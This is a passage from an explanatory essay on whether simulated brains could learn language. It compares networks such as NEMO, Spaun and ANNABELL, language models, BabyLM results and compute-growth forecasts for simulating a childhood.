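The network could learn all six orders of subject, verb and object if most of its training sentences had an object. If fewer than half did, it could not learn verb–object–subject, object–subject–verb or object–verb–subject, however long it trained. These are the three rarest orders among the world's languages. Mitropolsky and Papadimitriou suggest that human brains may find them hard for a similar reason. The match is interesting, but three orders picked at random from the six would be the three rarest one time in 20,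 and linguists knew which orders were rare long before anyone designed the network.

### What the builders supplied

The two word areas begin with random connections and no assemblies, so Mitropolsky and Papadimitriou's description of the network as a blank slate is true of them. Most of what surrounds these areas is in place from the start.

The network can already recognise and pronounce every word, so it never has to find words in a stream of speech. It also starts with an assembly for each object and action. In the word-order experiment it is given the roles in each scene, on the assumption that a primate brain works these out without language. The distinction between nouns and verbs is partly built in, because one word area has strong links to vision and the other to movement. The network learns which words belong in which area, but both areas are there from the start. Mitropolsky and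 Papadimitriou argue that ordinary brain development could produce these areas and links, though they are less sure about the assemblies for mood.

The experiment leaves out adjectives, adverbs and function words such as "the". Mitropolsky and Papadimitriou expect function words to make learning easier, since the word after "a" is likely to be a noun, but they haven't shown this. Abstract words such as "bravery" are harder to add, because the method depends on seeing or doing what a word means. The network also doesn't learn to put one sentence inside another or to handle words with several meanings. Of the four things that "learning language" can mean, it does the first for concrete words and part of the second.

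Researchers are now studying some of these omissions. *Beyond Deep Learning* (2026) uses similar assemblies to divide speech into segments and classify its sounds, the stage that NEMO's language experiment skips. If the two kinds of network could be joined, the learner would start from something closer to what an infant hears.

### Why short runs are cheap

The NEMO experiments don't need a supercomputer. Papadimitriou (2023), in *How does the brain create language?*, says that a shortcut he calls lazy simulation makes it possible to run a few seconds of brain time on a laptop. He compares the work of a full simulation with that of the shortcut, where $n$ is the number of neurons in an area, $p$ the chance of a connection and $T$ the number of steps:

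$$\text{full: } p\,n^2\,T \qquad\qquad \text{lazy: } p\,k^2\,T^2$$

With a million neurons per area, 1,000 of them firing at a time, and 100 steps (two seconds), the shortcut takes 10,000 times less computation. This agrees with the speedup Papadimitriou reports.

Part of the saving comes from ignoring the synapses of neurons that aren't firing, as many spiking simulators do. The rest comes from NEMO's connections being random, which lets the program leave a neuron out until it first fires and only then generate its connections. After $T$ steps, at most $kT$ neurons have fired, so early in a run the program has few connections to track.

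This second saving shrinks as the run gets longer. While the formula applies, doubling the simulated time quadruples the work, so an hour takes about 130,000 times as much as ten seconds. The work per step stops growing when an area runs out of neurons that have never fired. If 1,000 neurons fired for the first time at every step, a million-neuron area would run out after 20 seconds. In practice it takes longer, because assemblies that have already formed fire repeatedly. But a simulation of several years would probably reach that point early on, and then need about as much work per step as an ordinary spiking simulation of the same network.

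That amount of work isn't prohibitive. The synapses within a million-neuron area would handle about 500 million synaptic events per second of brain time, and the gaming card that ran the microcircuit processed 3.5 billion per second. Memory would be more of a problem, because the area's 10 billion internal synapses would take up 200 gigabytes at the 20 bytes per plastic synapse used in Pastorelli and colleagues' program.

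The learning rule would fail sooner. In the basic model, synapses only get stronger, by 5% with each use, so after 1,000 uses a synapse would be about 10<sup>21</sup> times its original strength. This does no harm in a 16-second run, but a simulated childhood would need some way for synapses to weaken. Papadimitriou lists forgetting among the possible additions to NEMO.

### Spaun's tasks and its speed

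Eliasmith's Spaun has more neurons than the NEMO networks that learned words, and its neurons are more realistic, but it has learned much less. The first version, from 2012, could do eight tasks, including copying a handwritten digit, repeating a list from memory, counting, identifying the digit at a given position in a list, and continuing a simple pattern of numbers. It took images of digits and symbols as input and answered by drawing with a simulated arm. A single network did all the tasks, and a symbol at the start indicated which one to perform.

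None of these tasks uses a natural language, and the questions put to Spaun are short codes. Spaun's builders calculated most of its connection strengths in advance. It does learn in one task, where it tries several options and gradually comes to choose the one rewarded most often. But the neuroscientist Christian Machens objected that it can't learn new tasks. This is a serious limitation for language, because a child has to acquire abilities that nobody has set up beforehand.

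Spaun has since grown from 2.5 million neurons to about 6.6 million. The time needed to simulate one second fell from 2.5 hours in 2012 to a reported 12 seconds in 2017, a 750-fold speedup. At that speed, simulating three years would take 36 years. The speedup helps researchers study the tasks Spaun already does, but it doesn't answer Machens's objection, because running a network faster doesn't give it a way to learn a new task.

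### Word learning in models of the cortex

Friedemann Pulvermüller, Max Garagnani, Rosario Tomasello and their colleagues take another approach, which they call brain-constrained modelling. Their networks imitate the main areas of the cortex and the known connections between them. The researchers train these networks with a Hebbian learning rule like NEMO's and look at where in the network word meanings end up.

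*A Neurobiologically Constrained Cortex Model of Semantic Grounding With Spiking Neurons* (Tomasello, Garagnani and colleagues, 2018) used this approach to study why some brain areas respond to all kinds of meaning, while others respond mainly to certain kinds, such as actions. Mitropolsky and Papadimitriou regard the model as a precursor of theirs because it learned concrete nouns and verbs together with their meanings. But they point out that it learned words one at a time, which they consider a much easier problem than learning from whole sentences, since apes can also learn isolated words.

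These networks are very small. In *From cortical and white matter structure to meaning*, each area that deals directly with the senses or with movement has 625 excitatory neurons. Even a hundred areas of that size would contain fewer neurons than the microcircuit. The researchers trained each of twelve separately generated networks on six words for actions and six for objects. To present a word, they activated 22 randomly chosen neurons in each of the relevant areas.

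The random patterns are deliberate. Real sights and sounds resemble one another, and a network might group words by meaning only because the inputs were similar. With random inputs, any difference between action words and object words has to come from the wiring and the learning rule. This makes the experiment more useful for explaining the layout of the brain, but the network never has to recognise real objects, such as a dog.

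Two studies using the same approach cover aspects of word learning that NEMO's language experiment doesn't. *Brain-constrained neural modeling explains fast mapping of words to meaning* (Constant, Pulvermüller and Tomasello, 2023) examines how a learner can attach a new word to a meaning after very few examples. *What is so hard about abstract words, anyways?* (Dobler, Stroppa and Pulvermüller, 2026) uses spiking networks with Hebbian learning to study why abstract words are difficult. Both studies address how words acquire meaning, and neither models grammar.

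### ANNABELL, a network that answers questions

ANNABELL learned the widest range of language of any of these systems. Golosio, Cangelosi and colleagues taught it through typed conversation in *A Cognitive Neural Architecture Able to Learn and Communicate through Natural Language* (2015). It has 2.1 million neurons, about as many as the first version of Spaun, but they don't spike and have no timing in milliseconds. ANNABELL therefore has a response time but no slowdown factor.

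ANNABELL stores the sentences it reads. It also links every group of up to four neighbouring words to the sentence they came from, so that it can later use the words to retrieve the sentence. To answer a question, it performs a series of simple operations, such as picking out a word, retrieving a stored sentence or sending words to the output. During training, it tries partly random series of operations until one produces the answer the teacher suggested. The teacher then rewards it, which strengthens the connections between each state of the network and the operation that followed.

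In this way ANNABELL learns procedures that it can apply to other words. In one test, it took the role of a four-year-old girl and was asked whether "your friend" is younger than "you". To answer, it had to identify the friend as Letizia, retrieve both ages, compare them and choose the right pronoun. It answered "no, she is older". Its builders included no special structure for counting, comparing numbers or replacing names with pronouns.

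In each round of the main tests, ANNABELL read 1,587 sentences with 595 different words. It correctly answered 82% of the questions about people, 85% of those about parts of the body and 95% of those about categories of animals. The test questions had the same structure as those in training but used different words. When Golosio and colleagues replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with random strings of letters, the scores were 88%, 88% and 77%, respectively. This is good evidence that ANNABELL had learned reusable patterns, though it still depended on sentences with a familiar structure.

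A harder test of ANNABELL used 462 kinds of sentence, many with a relative clause. ANNABELL had to identify who did what to whom in kinds of sentence that weren't in its training. It got 9% of the individual roles wrong and made at least one mistake in 37% of the sentences. An earlier network by Hinaut and Dominey, built specifically for this task, also got 9% of the roles wrong, but made mistakes in 24% of the sentences.

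The researchers aimed for the level of a child of about four and took some of the material from tests for young children. They also based one conversation on a real one between a mother and her son, who was nearly six. ANNABELL's side of it resembled the boy's in length and variety of words, but the researchers had trained it on a similar conversation that they wrote themselves, so the resemblance shows less than it seems to. ANNABELL also had no senses, so it learned that the turtle is a reptile only from a sentence. *Learning Actions From Natural Language Instructions Using an ON-World Embodied Cognitive Architecture* later used the same framework to learn actions from instructions.

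After all its training, ANNABELL took an average of 9.5 seconds to answer a question on a graphics processor with 1,536 cores. The usual gap between speakers in a conversation is 200 milliseconds, so ANNABELL would have to be almost 50 times faster to keep up. A current graphics card would probably provide much of that speedup. But the time per answer rose as ANNABELL learned, because it had more connections to check.

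### Is size the limit, or the learning method?

| System | Neurons | What it can do | What its builders supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEMO, language learning | 0.5–1.5 million in the vocabulary experiment | Learn about 20 concrete words (as of 2023); put words in order to describe new scenes | Word sounds, meanings, roles in each scene, areas for nouns and verbs |
| Spaun | 2.5 million, later 6.6 million | Perform tasks with digits; no natural language | Most connection strengths, the set of tasks |
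| Brain-constrained models | Hundreds per area | Link about a dozen words to actions and objects | Cortical wiring, patterns for words and meanings |
| ANNABELL | 2.1 million | Answer typed questions, with 595 words in its input | Separate words, the list of mental operations, a teacher's answers |

Size does not seem to be the main limit on how much language these networks know. Spaun has the most neurons and uses no language, although its builders never intended it to learn one. ANNABELL is smaller than Spaun's later version but can answer hundreds of questions in English. The difference comes from what each network can learn and how its parts fit together. When Golosio and colleagues removed ANNABELL's store for current goals, its score fell from 86.5% to 66.5%. When they instead removed the part that compares words, it fell to 76%.

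Both networks also had plenty of capacity they had no way to use, and more neurons would only have added to it. With 50 neurons per word, a NEMO word area of 100,000 neurons has room for 2,000 words even if no two words share a neuron, but the system learned only about ten nouns and ten verbs. ANNABELL needed only 27 million of its 33 billion possible connections, less than 0.1%.

NEMO can handle much more grammar when someone writes the rules in, which is the best evidence that learning is the limit. *A Biologically Plausible Parser* (Mitropolsky, Collins and Papadimitriou, 2021) describes a version that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. Each word has a set of commands that open and close connections between areas, and together these commands serve as the grammar. The network correctly analysed all 200 test sentences, which used 100 words and ten sentence patterns that it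 was designed to handle. Mitropolsky's later *Towards a Computational Theory of the Brain* extended the method to sentences inside other sentences, with some extra assumptions about memory. This version of NEMO has about ten million neurons, so a network of roughly that size can represent a fair amount of English grammar, but nobody has found a way for it to learn that grammar from examples.

Mitropolsky also proved that NEMO can in principle carry out any computation, if it has neurons that can silence whole areas. He calls the construction in his proof wildly unrealistic as biology. Still, the proof means that the model's simplicity is no fundamental barrier to language, though getting the right connections to form remains the difficulty.

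The builders' plans also mostly concern the method. Mitropolsky wanted to go from 20 words to 100 and eventually to thousands, and said this might require changing the basic model. His attempts to teach the network two languages had partly worked but were very unstable. Abstract words need a new way to represent meaning, and Mitropolsky and Papadimitriou think embedded sentences also need further work. Making the areas ten times larger would not solve any of these problems.

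Size may still matter, because NEMO's operations work with high probability rather than with certainty, and larger areas may make them more reliable. The published experiments change the vocabulary, the word order and the strength of plasticity, but none changes only the number of neurons, so they would not reveal whether Diesmann is right that large networks do things that small ones can't. A simple test would be to train the same NEMO network with 10 and 100 times as many neurons per area, and see whether it learns more words or becomes stable with two languages.

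These networks are small partly because their builders supply finished words and, in most cases, finished meanings. A child has to learn both through hearing, vision and movement. In the rough anatomical estimate given earlier, language, hearing and vision together take up about 7 billion cortical neurons. A network that had to learn all this could easily need thousands of times more neurons than NEMO's, but no group yet has a learning method that would use that many neurons to learn language. The NEMO result makes it less likely that a gorilla fails to learn word order because it has too few neurons, since a network with a few million learned it once its builders had arranged the right areas and connections.

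## Evidence from artificial networks that use language

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, handle far more language than any simulated brain, although their builders did not try to imitate neurons closely. They are artificial networks that learn to predict text. A model receives a passage cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates how likely each possible next token is. During training, a procedure called backpropagation compares these predictions with the actual text and works backwards through the network to find how each adjustable number, or parameter, should change to reduce the error. A parameter is the nearest equivalent to the strength of a synapse. The network does not simulate spikes or the passage of time, and training runs as fast as the computers allow.

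A network can therefore learn language without spikes and without running in real time. Language models are a less certain guide to how large a brain simulation must be, because they train on far more words than a child hears and learn by backpropagation, which neuroscientists haven't observed in brains.

### Parameters and synapses

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. The cortex has roughly 90 to 900 times as many synapses as GPT-3 has parameters, and the classical language areas alone have 6 to 57 times as many.

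GPT-3 also takes little computing to run at the speed of conversation. Each token takes about two operations per parameter. People talk at 100 to 300 words per minute, according to Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles*, and he allows two tokens per word, which makes about 3 to 10 tokens per second:

$$2 \times 1.75 \times 10^{11} \times (3 \text{ to } 10) \approx 1 \text{ to } 3.5 \times 10^{12} \text{ FLOP/s}$$

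For a billion neurons, Carlsmith's assumptions gave 10<sup>11</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup>, so GPT-3 is towards the low end of that range.

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes compares GPT-3 with the cortex more directly. He assumes that a tenth of the cortex does the kind of work GPT-3 does and a thought takes about 0.3 seconds. If the whole cortex runs at 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, that tenth does 3×10<sup>12</sup> operations per thought. He estimates that one GPT-3 prediction, including the backward pass for learning from it, takes a tenth as many. A commenter raised the GPT-3 figure to about 8×10<sup>11</sup> and suggested that the brain's could be as low as 3×10<sup>11</sup>. Since a token isn't really a thought, we can conclude at most that the two figures are within about a factor of ten of each other.

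Parameters and synapses are hard to compare because an artificial network can reuse one parameter where a brain needs many synapses. Byrnes gives the example of the visual cortex, which has perhaps hundreds of thousands of small patches that must each learn to detect edges in their own part of the scene. An artificial image network can learn one edge detector and apply it everywhere. A language model similarly applies the same parameters to every word in a passage. A simulation that stores each synapse separately can't save memory this way, so it may need many more synapses than a language model needs parameters.

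Language models also start from much simpler input than children do. Olin-Ammentorp cites an estimate that the human senses produce about 2 gigabytes of information per second. A transcript of even fast speech carries about 60 bits per second, using his figure of 12 bits per English word. People have already turned sounds and sights into words in the text these models receive, so the models' success is weak evidence of how many neurons a child needs for hearing and vision.

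The commenter on Byrnes's article thinks the comparison is evidence about the language areas themselves. He cites experiments in which activity inside language models resembled activity in those areas, and concludes that the two perform mostly the same computation. Byrnes replied by imagining that the visual cortex reused its edge detectors, as real image networks do, but that scientists had only invented networks that don't. They would find similar features in similar layers and wrongly conclude that the brain worked like their networks. The main clue to their mistake would be that the brain learned from fewer examples. Children learn from far less language than language models do, so Byrnes's objection is hard to dismiss.

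### Three years of brain activity and a training run

Three years is about 10<sup>8</sup> seconds. If a brain needs 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, three years of activity takes

$$10^{15} \times 10^{8} = 10^{23} \text{ FLOP}$$

Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks the computing used in AI, estimated in 2025 that training GPT-4 took about 2×10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The commenter on Byrnes's article gives 3×10<sup>23</sup> for GPT-3.

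| Carlsmith's value for the brain | Three years of brain activity | GPT-3's training, by comparison | GPT-4's training, by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s | 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP | 300 times as much | 20,000 times as much |
| Central: 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s | 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | 3 times as much | 200 times as much |
| High: 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 3% as much | twice as much |

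Training GPT-4 took more arithmetic than simulating early childhood would, even at the top of Carlsmith's range. A simulation of a billion neurons would need only 10<sup>19</sup> to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. But the most detailed neuron models, which simulate each cell with its own seven-layer network, would take 2×10<sup>29</sup> FLOP for the whole brain, 10,000 times GPT-4's total.

These totals understate how hard a simulation is. Training a language model consists mostly of dense matrix multiplication, which AI chips do best, whereas Feng and colleagues' brain-scale simulation ran at about 1% of its machine's peak speed. At that efficiency, 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP of simulation would occupy a machine for as long as 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP at full speed. That is still no more than GPT-4's total, so if simple neuron models are good enough, the amount of computing doesn't prevent a simulated childhood.

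### Training on a child's share of words

In *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) write that children can learn a language from fewer than 100 million words, while large language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. BabyLM is a yearly competition, begun in 2023, to train models on an amount of language closer to what a child receives. One track allows 100 million words of text and another 10 million.

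The usual test is BLiMP, a set of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "Mary likes her bike" and "Mary like her bike". A model passes a pair if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares models' scores with a human score of about 90%, which comes from 20 people who each judged 335 pairs. Their pooled judgements scored 96%.

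| Model | BLiMP after training on 10 million words | After 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| ELC-BERT, 2023 winner | 80% | 85% |
| GPT-BERT, 2024 winner | 71% or 81% | 86% |
| 2025 winners on language tasks | 71% | 77% |
| GPT-2, a standard design | 66% | 75% |

Bazin and colleagues give both figures for GPT-BERT's smaller version, one in their table and the other in their text, but the best result on 10 million words is about 80% either way. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English score on the 2026 leaderboard by 6 May was 80.75%, with about 100 million words. A network can therefore learn much of this grammar from no more words than a child hears, though none of these models quite reached the human score.

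A child hears each sentence once, but most of these models went through their text several times. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) distinguishes a limit on text from a limit on exposure. A thousand-word article used ten times counts as ten thousand words of exposure. Since 2025, the rules have capped exposure at ten times the text limit, or a billion words in the larger track. Children in the most talkative families in Dupoux's table hear about 18 million words a year, including speech not addressed to them, so hearing a billion words would take 55 years. Bazin and colleagues cite evidence that by age five, after about 50 million words, children process grammar much as adults do.

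BLiMP also covers mostly common constructions. Turning a statement into a question is a better test of whether a learner understands sentence structure. For example, "Mary who doesn't like her car does like her bike" becomes "Does Mary who doesn't like her car like her bike?" The speaker has to move the verb that belongs to the main clause, rather than the first verb in the sentence. Bazin and colleagues report an experiment with networks trained on 9.6 million words of conversations with children. A transformer, the design used in most language models, followed the correct rule 26% of the time, and an older kind of network did so 15% of the time. On a broader test of such constructions, a GPT-2 model trained on child-oriented text scored 65% after 10 million words and 69% after 50 million, so more text of the same kind helped very little.

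The gap is wider in understanding. In *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026), a model with 360 million parameters, trained on 37 million words, scored 74% on BLiMP but 51% on a test of everyday knowledge where guessing gives 50%. It scored 17% when choosing from five answers about what was in a set of boxes after someone had moved objects between them. In conversation, speakers rely on each other to be relevant and truthful. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, highlight a paper that tested whether models trained on 100 million words notice when someone breaks these expectations. The models did much worse than children.

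### Can size make up for scarce data?

The commenter on Byrnes's article gives a good argument for expecting size to matter. He suggests that a larger network can learn more from each example, though it needs more computing per example. On this view, language models can stay fairly small because they have plenty of text, while a brain needs many synapses because it gets few words. He estimates that the language areas use 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP over about 30 years, which is less than GPT-3's training used, and they learn from far less data.

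Byrnes added a possible mechanism in 2024. A learner may need to use most of its capacity to keep track of a huge number of possible explanations, nearly all of them wrong, in case evidence for one of them builds up. This would explain why engineers often get better results by training a large network and then compressing it than by training a small one from the start. It would also mean that a network too small to learn a language could still store one that a larger network had learned.

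BabyLM results offer only weak support. On 10 million words, the 360-million-parameter model scored 70% on BLiMP, compared with 66% for a GPT-2 model a third of its size. But the smaller version of ELC-BERT scored 80% with 24 million parameters. Part of ELC-BERT's advantage comes from being trained to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, whereas GPT-2 is trained to predict each word from only the text before it. Charpentier and colleagues found no strong relationship between training compute and overall score in either text-only track. Bazin and colleagues note that a network too large for its data may fit its examples instead of learning general rules.

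All these networks are much smaller than a brain. Twenty-four million parameters is less than a tenth of the number of synapses in the cortical microcircuit. The results can't rule out that a network with trillions of connections would learn better from little data, but they show that changing the learning method can matter more than making a network 15 times larger.

Adding other parts of a child's experience hasn't helped much so far. One 2025 BabyLM track supplied pictures with captions, and its only entry averaged 49% on the language tasks, against 63% for the best text-only model. In another track, models could learn from a larger teacher model. The winner wrote endings to stories, which the teacher scored for coherence, readability and creativity. It averaged 54%, so feedback from a simulated adult was less useful than additional ordinary text. This is weak evidence about what children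 need, though, because captioned pictures and scores for stories are poor substitutes for a parent and a shared world. In 2026, BabyLM merged both kinds of training into its main tracks.

Even the kind of language seems to matter less for these models than we might expect. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words scored 61% on BLiMP whether the words came from conversations with children or from Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that children and language models learn differently. It could also mean that BLiMP doesn't measure what speech to children is good for teaching. On the test of rarer constructions, a model trained on child-oriented text did better than one trained on Wikipedia.

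### Language models with spikes

Some recent language models use spikes. *SpikingBrain* (2025) presents two, with 7 and 76 billion parameters, and reports that both perform as well as many ordinary open-source models. The larger has about three times as many parameters as the macaque model of Golosio and colleagues has synapses.

The developers converted existing language models to a new design and then continued training them, using less than 2% of the usual training data. But 2% of a trillion words is still 20 billion, more than 400 times the 44 million words that adults address to a child over four years in Dupoux's highest estimate. The original models had also already learned from much more. SpikingBrain is therefore evidence that a network can use language while sending spikes, but not that a spiking network could learn language from the beginning or from a child's experience.

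Its spikes also serve a different purpose from those in a brain simulation. They are meant to save energy, since a unit that sends no spike needs little computation. *SpikingBrain2.0* (2026), which introduces a successor, gives a theoretical energy saving of more than 40 times for the 7-billion-parameter model. It also reports that the model starts answering over 100 times faster when the input is four million tokens long. Much of that speedup probably comes from a way of relating distant words that takes less computation and doesn't depend on spikes. None of this makes a network with realistic synapses and millisecond timing faster to simulate.

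### Training costs and running costs

Byrnes points out that brains and language models divide their computing very differently between learning and use. By age 20, a competent engineer's brain has done about 20 times the computing it does in a year of work. For AI, he cites the researcher Holden Karnofsky's estimate that this ratio might be "several hundred million", seven orders of magnitude higher.

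Karnofsky's figure seems to be an extrapolation to future systems, and the ratio for GPT-3 is much smaller. At conversational speed, GPT-3 would use roughly 4×10<sup>19</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP in a year of non-stop talking. Its training took about 3,000 to 8,000 times that, a ratio two to three orders of magnitude above the brain's.

Byrnes doesn't claim to know the reason for the difference, beyond the fact that the two learn in different ways. He mentions one possible explanation, that a brain of human size would ideally learn for millions of years but people die long before that. He thinks there is some truth in this but doubts it is the main reason. If a simulation learned as a brain does, its builders could budget for training by multiplying the cost of running it by the length of a childhood, but if it needed as much experience as a language model, three simulated years would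 be far too few.

### Could many copies share one childhood?

Language models finish training quickly partly because they learn from many passages at once. For the 2025 competition, Charpentier and colleagues trained a small GPT-BERT in 9,914 steps of 16,384 tokens each, or about 10,000 words. A brain simulation with one-millisecond steps must run about 95 billion steps in sequence to cover three years. Training AlphaStar, a program that plays the computer game StarCraft II, used about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, the same as three years of brain activity at Carlsmith's central estimate. It took 14 days because many copies played at once.

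Byrnes has considered whether the builders of a simulated brain could run several copies at once and combine what they learned into one brain. For example, ten copies of a model that works like an eight-year-old's brain might spend an hour on different activities, with one reading about trucks, another watching a programme about baking, and a third building a sandcastle in a virtual world. The combined brain would have to learn as much as if it had done all ten activities in turn. For his estimates, Byrnes cautiously assumed, as a sceptical biologist might, that the brain's way of learning doesn't allow this.

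A critic replied that animals provide no evidence either way because they can't split into copies and merge again, so there was no selection pressure to make that possible or to prevent it. The critic also argued that each experience gives only a noisy indication of how a network should change, and averaging over many gives a better one. In one image-recognition experiment, a network needed 117,000 training steps when each step used a small batch of pictures, but only 3,000 when each used the whole collection. With enough computers, that would make training 39 times faster.

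Byrnes thought parallel learning would probably help, but that it couldn't shorten a childhood without limit, because some things have to be learned in order, such as multiplication before advanced algebra. He didn't know whether parallel copies would reduce 30 years of learning to 15, or to 2. Language probably has some of this ordering too, since a learner that knows no words can't get much from a story. But Dupoux observed that children learn sounds, words and grammar more or less together, which suggests that the order is fairly loose.

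Networks like NEMO might be harder to merge than language models. What a network has already learned partly determines which cells form a word's assembly, so two copies trained on different sentences containing "dog" could store the word in different cells. Adding their changes might then produce two weak assemblies instead of one strong one. NEMO runs on a laptop, so researchers could test this with little computing power.

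If merging works, a simulation could finish learning in a reasonable time without running in real time. Thirty copies of a simulation that runs 30 times slower than real time could together get through three years of experience in three years, but they would need 30 machines, and each copy would still be too slow to talk to.

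## The ten-to-fifteen-year forecast and its record

In 2015 Eliasmith assumed that computing capacity doubles every 18 months, which means it grows about 100-fold in ten years and 1,000-fold in fifteen. At that rate, ten to fifteen years is a reasonable forecast for closing a compute gap of two or three orders of magnitude. It is too short for the gap of four to six orders of magnitude between the cortical microcircuit and the language areas or the whole brain.

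His own forecast was much longer, at about fifty years for machines with human-level intelligence and physical ability. A table in his essay lists how many neurons ordinary and neuromorphic computers would simulate in real time by each date, and what behaviour that would make possible.

At his rate, capacity grows about ten-billion-fold in fifty years. Spaun ran 2.5 million neurons 9,000 times slower than real time, which is roughly as much work per second as running 280 neurons in real time. A whole brain has 10<sup>11</sup> neurons, 8.6 orders of magnitude more, and growth at his rate would take 43 years to reach that, close to his figure of fifty. But he also expected neuromorphic projects to run billions of neurons in real time within three or four years. A whole brain is at most two orders of magnitude larger than that, which would take at most ten more years. If he was right about that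 hardware, most of the fifty years must be for solving problems other than size.

### From the size of a gap to a date

If capacity doubles every 18 months, the number of years needed to close a gap of $G$ times is

$$t = 1.5 \times \log_2 G \approx 5 \times \log_{10} G$$

Some computers have improved faster than this. Pilz and colleagues estimated in April 2025 that the performance of AI supercomputers was growing 2.5-fold a year, which means doubling about every nine months, or growing tenfold every two and a half years.

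| Gap | A measured gap of about this size | Years, doubling every 18 months | Years, growing 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | Lu and colleagues' human-scale network to real time (65 times) | 10 | 5 |
| 1,000 times | Microcircuit, with its extra speed exchanged for size, to 1 billion neurons | 15 | 7.5 |
| 10,000 times | Microcircuit in real time to 1 billion neurons | 20 | 10 |
| 100,000 times | Microcircuit in real time to the cortex (slightly more) | 25 | 13 |
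| 1,000,000 times | Microcircuit in real time to the whole brain | 30 | 15 |

The forecast that a gap of four to six orders of magnitude will close in ten to fifteen years depends on brain simulations improving as fast as AI supercomputers have. There is good reason to doubt this, because performance figures for AI supercomputers measure arithmetic, while the speed of spiking simulations depends mainly on memory and communication, so faster arithmetic alone would hardly help.

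Part of the growth also comes from buying more chips. This lets a laboratory simulate a larger network but doesn't necessarily make a given network run faster, as the microcircuit showed. More chips also cost more and use more electricity. AI companies pay for them because they expect to sell what their models produce. Nobody has a comparable commercial reason to simulate a cortex, so most of the largest brain simulations have run on shared public machines. Fifteen years of 2.5-fold annual growth would multiply performance by about 930,000, but even AI companies probably can't keep increasing their spending for that long.

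### How fast spiking simulations have improved

The microcircuit gives a more direct measure of progress. In 2018 a single graphics processor took about 1.8 seconds to simulate one second of its activity, and the record in 2026 is 0.044 seconds. That is a 41-fold speedup in eight years, almost exactly the 40-fold that Eliasmith's rule gives. Most of the speedup came by 2023, when the best machine ran the network 20 times faster than real time. The record speed has risen by only about 14% since then, whereas three years at Eliasmith's rate would have quadrupled it. A network of 77,000 neurons may be too small to benefit from further hardware, in which case larger networks could still speed up.

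For those, there is a rougher comparison. Goodman (2015), in *Neural simulation on diverse computational hardware*, mentions a recent simulation of about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons in which a single second took 50 days on 27 machines. Lu and colleagues needed 65 seconds in 2022 for a network of about the same number of neurons:

$$\frac{50 \text{ days}}{65 \text{ s}} \approx 66{,}000 \qquad\qquad \frac{14{,}012 \text{ GPUs}}{27 \text{ machines}} \approx 520$$

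Most of the improvement, measured in orders of magnitude, came from using 520 times as many machines, and laboratories can't keep adding machines indefinitely. The remaining factor of about 130 is the improvement per machine, which would take ten and a half years at Eliasmith's rate. The two runs are at least seven years apart, and their networks differ in neuron models and connections, so the comparison can't show whether his rate is slightly too slow or too fast. But it suggests that progress per machine has been closer to his rate than to the rate for AI supercomputers.

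### The best case: a simulated childhood within twelve years

The forecast looks most plausible if we start from the largest machines instead of the small benchmark. A simulation of a billion simple neurons may run only 10 to 100 times slower than real time on existing supercomputers. At Eliasmith's rate of one doubling in computing power every 18 months, closing that gap would take five to ten years. If learning doubles the computing needed, it would add another 18 months.

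A laboratory also doesn't have to wait for real time before it starts. At a slowdown of 30, three years of experience would take 90 years on today's machine, but a laboratory that waits will have a faster one. If it waits $w$ years and then runs the whole childhood on the machine it buys, the total time in years is

$$T(w) = w + \frac{90}{2^{\,w/1.5}}$$

The laboratory would finish soonest by waiting about eight years before starting the run. The run would then take just over two years and end a little more than ten years from now. For a slowdown of 65, like that of Lu and colleagues' network, the best wait is nearly ten years, and the run would end about twelve years from now.

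Failed attempts would also soon matter less. In the example with a slowdown of 30, a second childhood, run on a new machine after the ten-year mark, would take about ten months, and a third would take less than seven. The laboratory could finish all three attempts within twelve years. This assumes that everything around the learner can also run faster than real time, so the parent would have to be a simulation too.

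The forecast depends on computers running the same network faster every year, but simulations of the microcircuit have recently stopped getting faster. It also depends on having a network that can learn from what it hears, which the largest simulations so far apparently can't do.

In 2015 Eliasmith wrote that computers were the main constraint on models like Spaun. His laboratory had tested several of its assumptions separately and found that they scaled well, but it couldn't run full-sized versions of the parts together. He saw no major conceptual obstacle to building a system as flexible and robust as a natural mind. In a later interview with the podcast Voices in AI, he went further, saying that researchers might not need theoretical advances to understand the brain in depth. He said they needed to apply existing methods on a much larger scale, which he called engineering.

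Since then, language models have shown that a network can learn to use language without hand-written grammar, which removes one reason for doubt. They also make chips like those used to set the microcircuit's current record more widely available.

### Eliasmith's expectations for 2019

Eliasmith wrote in his essay that projects were expected to simulate billions of neurons in real time within three to four years, or by about 2019. He cited SpiNNaker as the example.

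By neuron count alone, the forecast nearly came true in 2019, when Yamazaki and colleagues simulated a cerebellum with about a billion neurons. SpiNNaker's real-time result for cortex that year was a microcircuit of 77,000 neurons. The two simulations differ in size by four orders of magnitude, so a forecast that counts only neurons can be right or badly wrong depending on which part of the brain is simulated.

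SpiNNaker's advertised capacity falls between those figures. Christian Huyck, who builds spiking agents at Middlesex University in London, writes in *Not Ready for Real Neural Nets* that the platform can simulate 500 million simple neurons in real time. At the density of the real-time microcircuit run, that many neurons would need 3.7 million chips. According to Goodman, the whole machine was to have a million cores, with several on each chip. The microcircuit is a demanding test with very short time steps, so a chip could simulate more neurons in other networks, but those networks would have to be much simpler or have far fewer connections.

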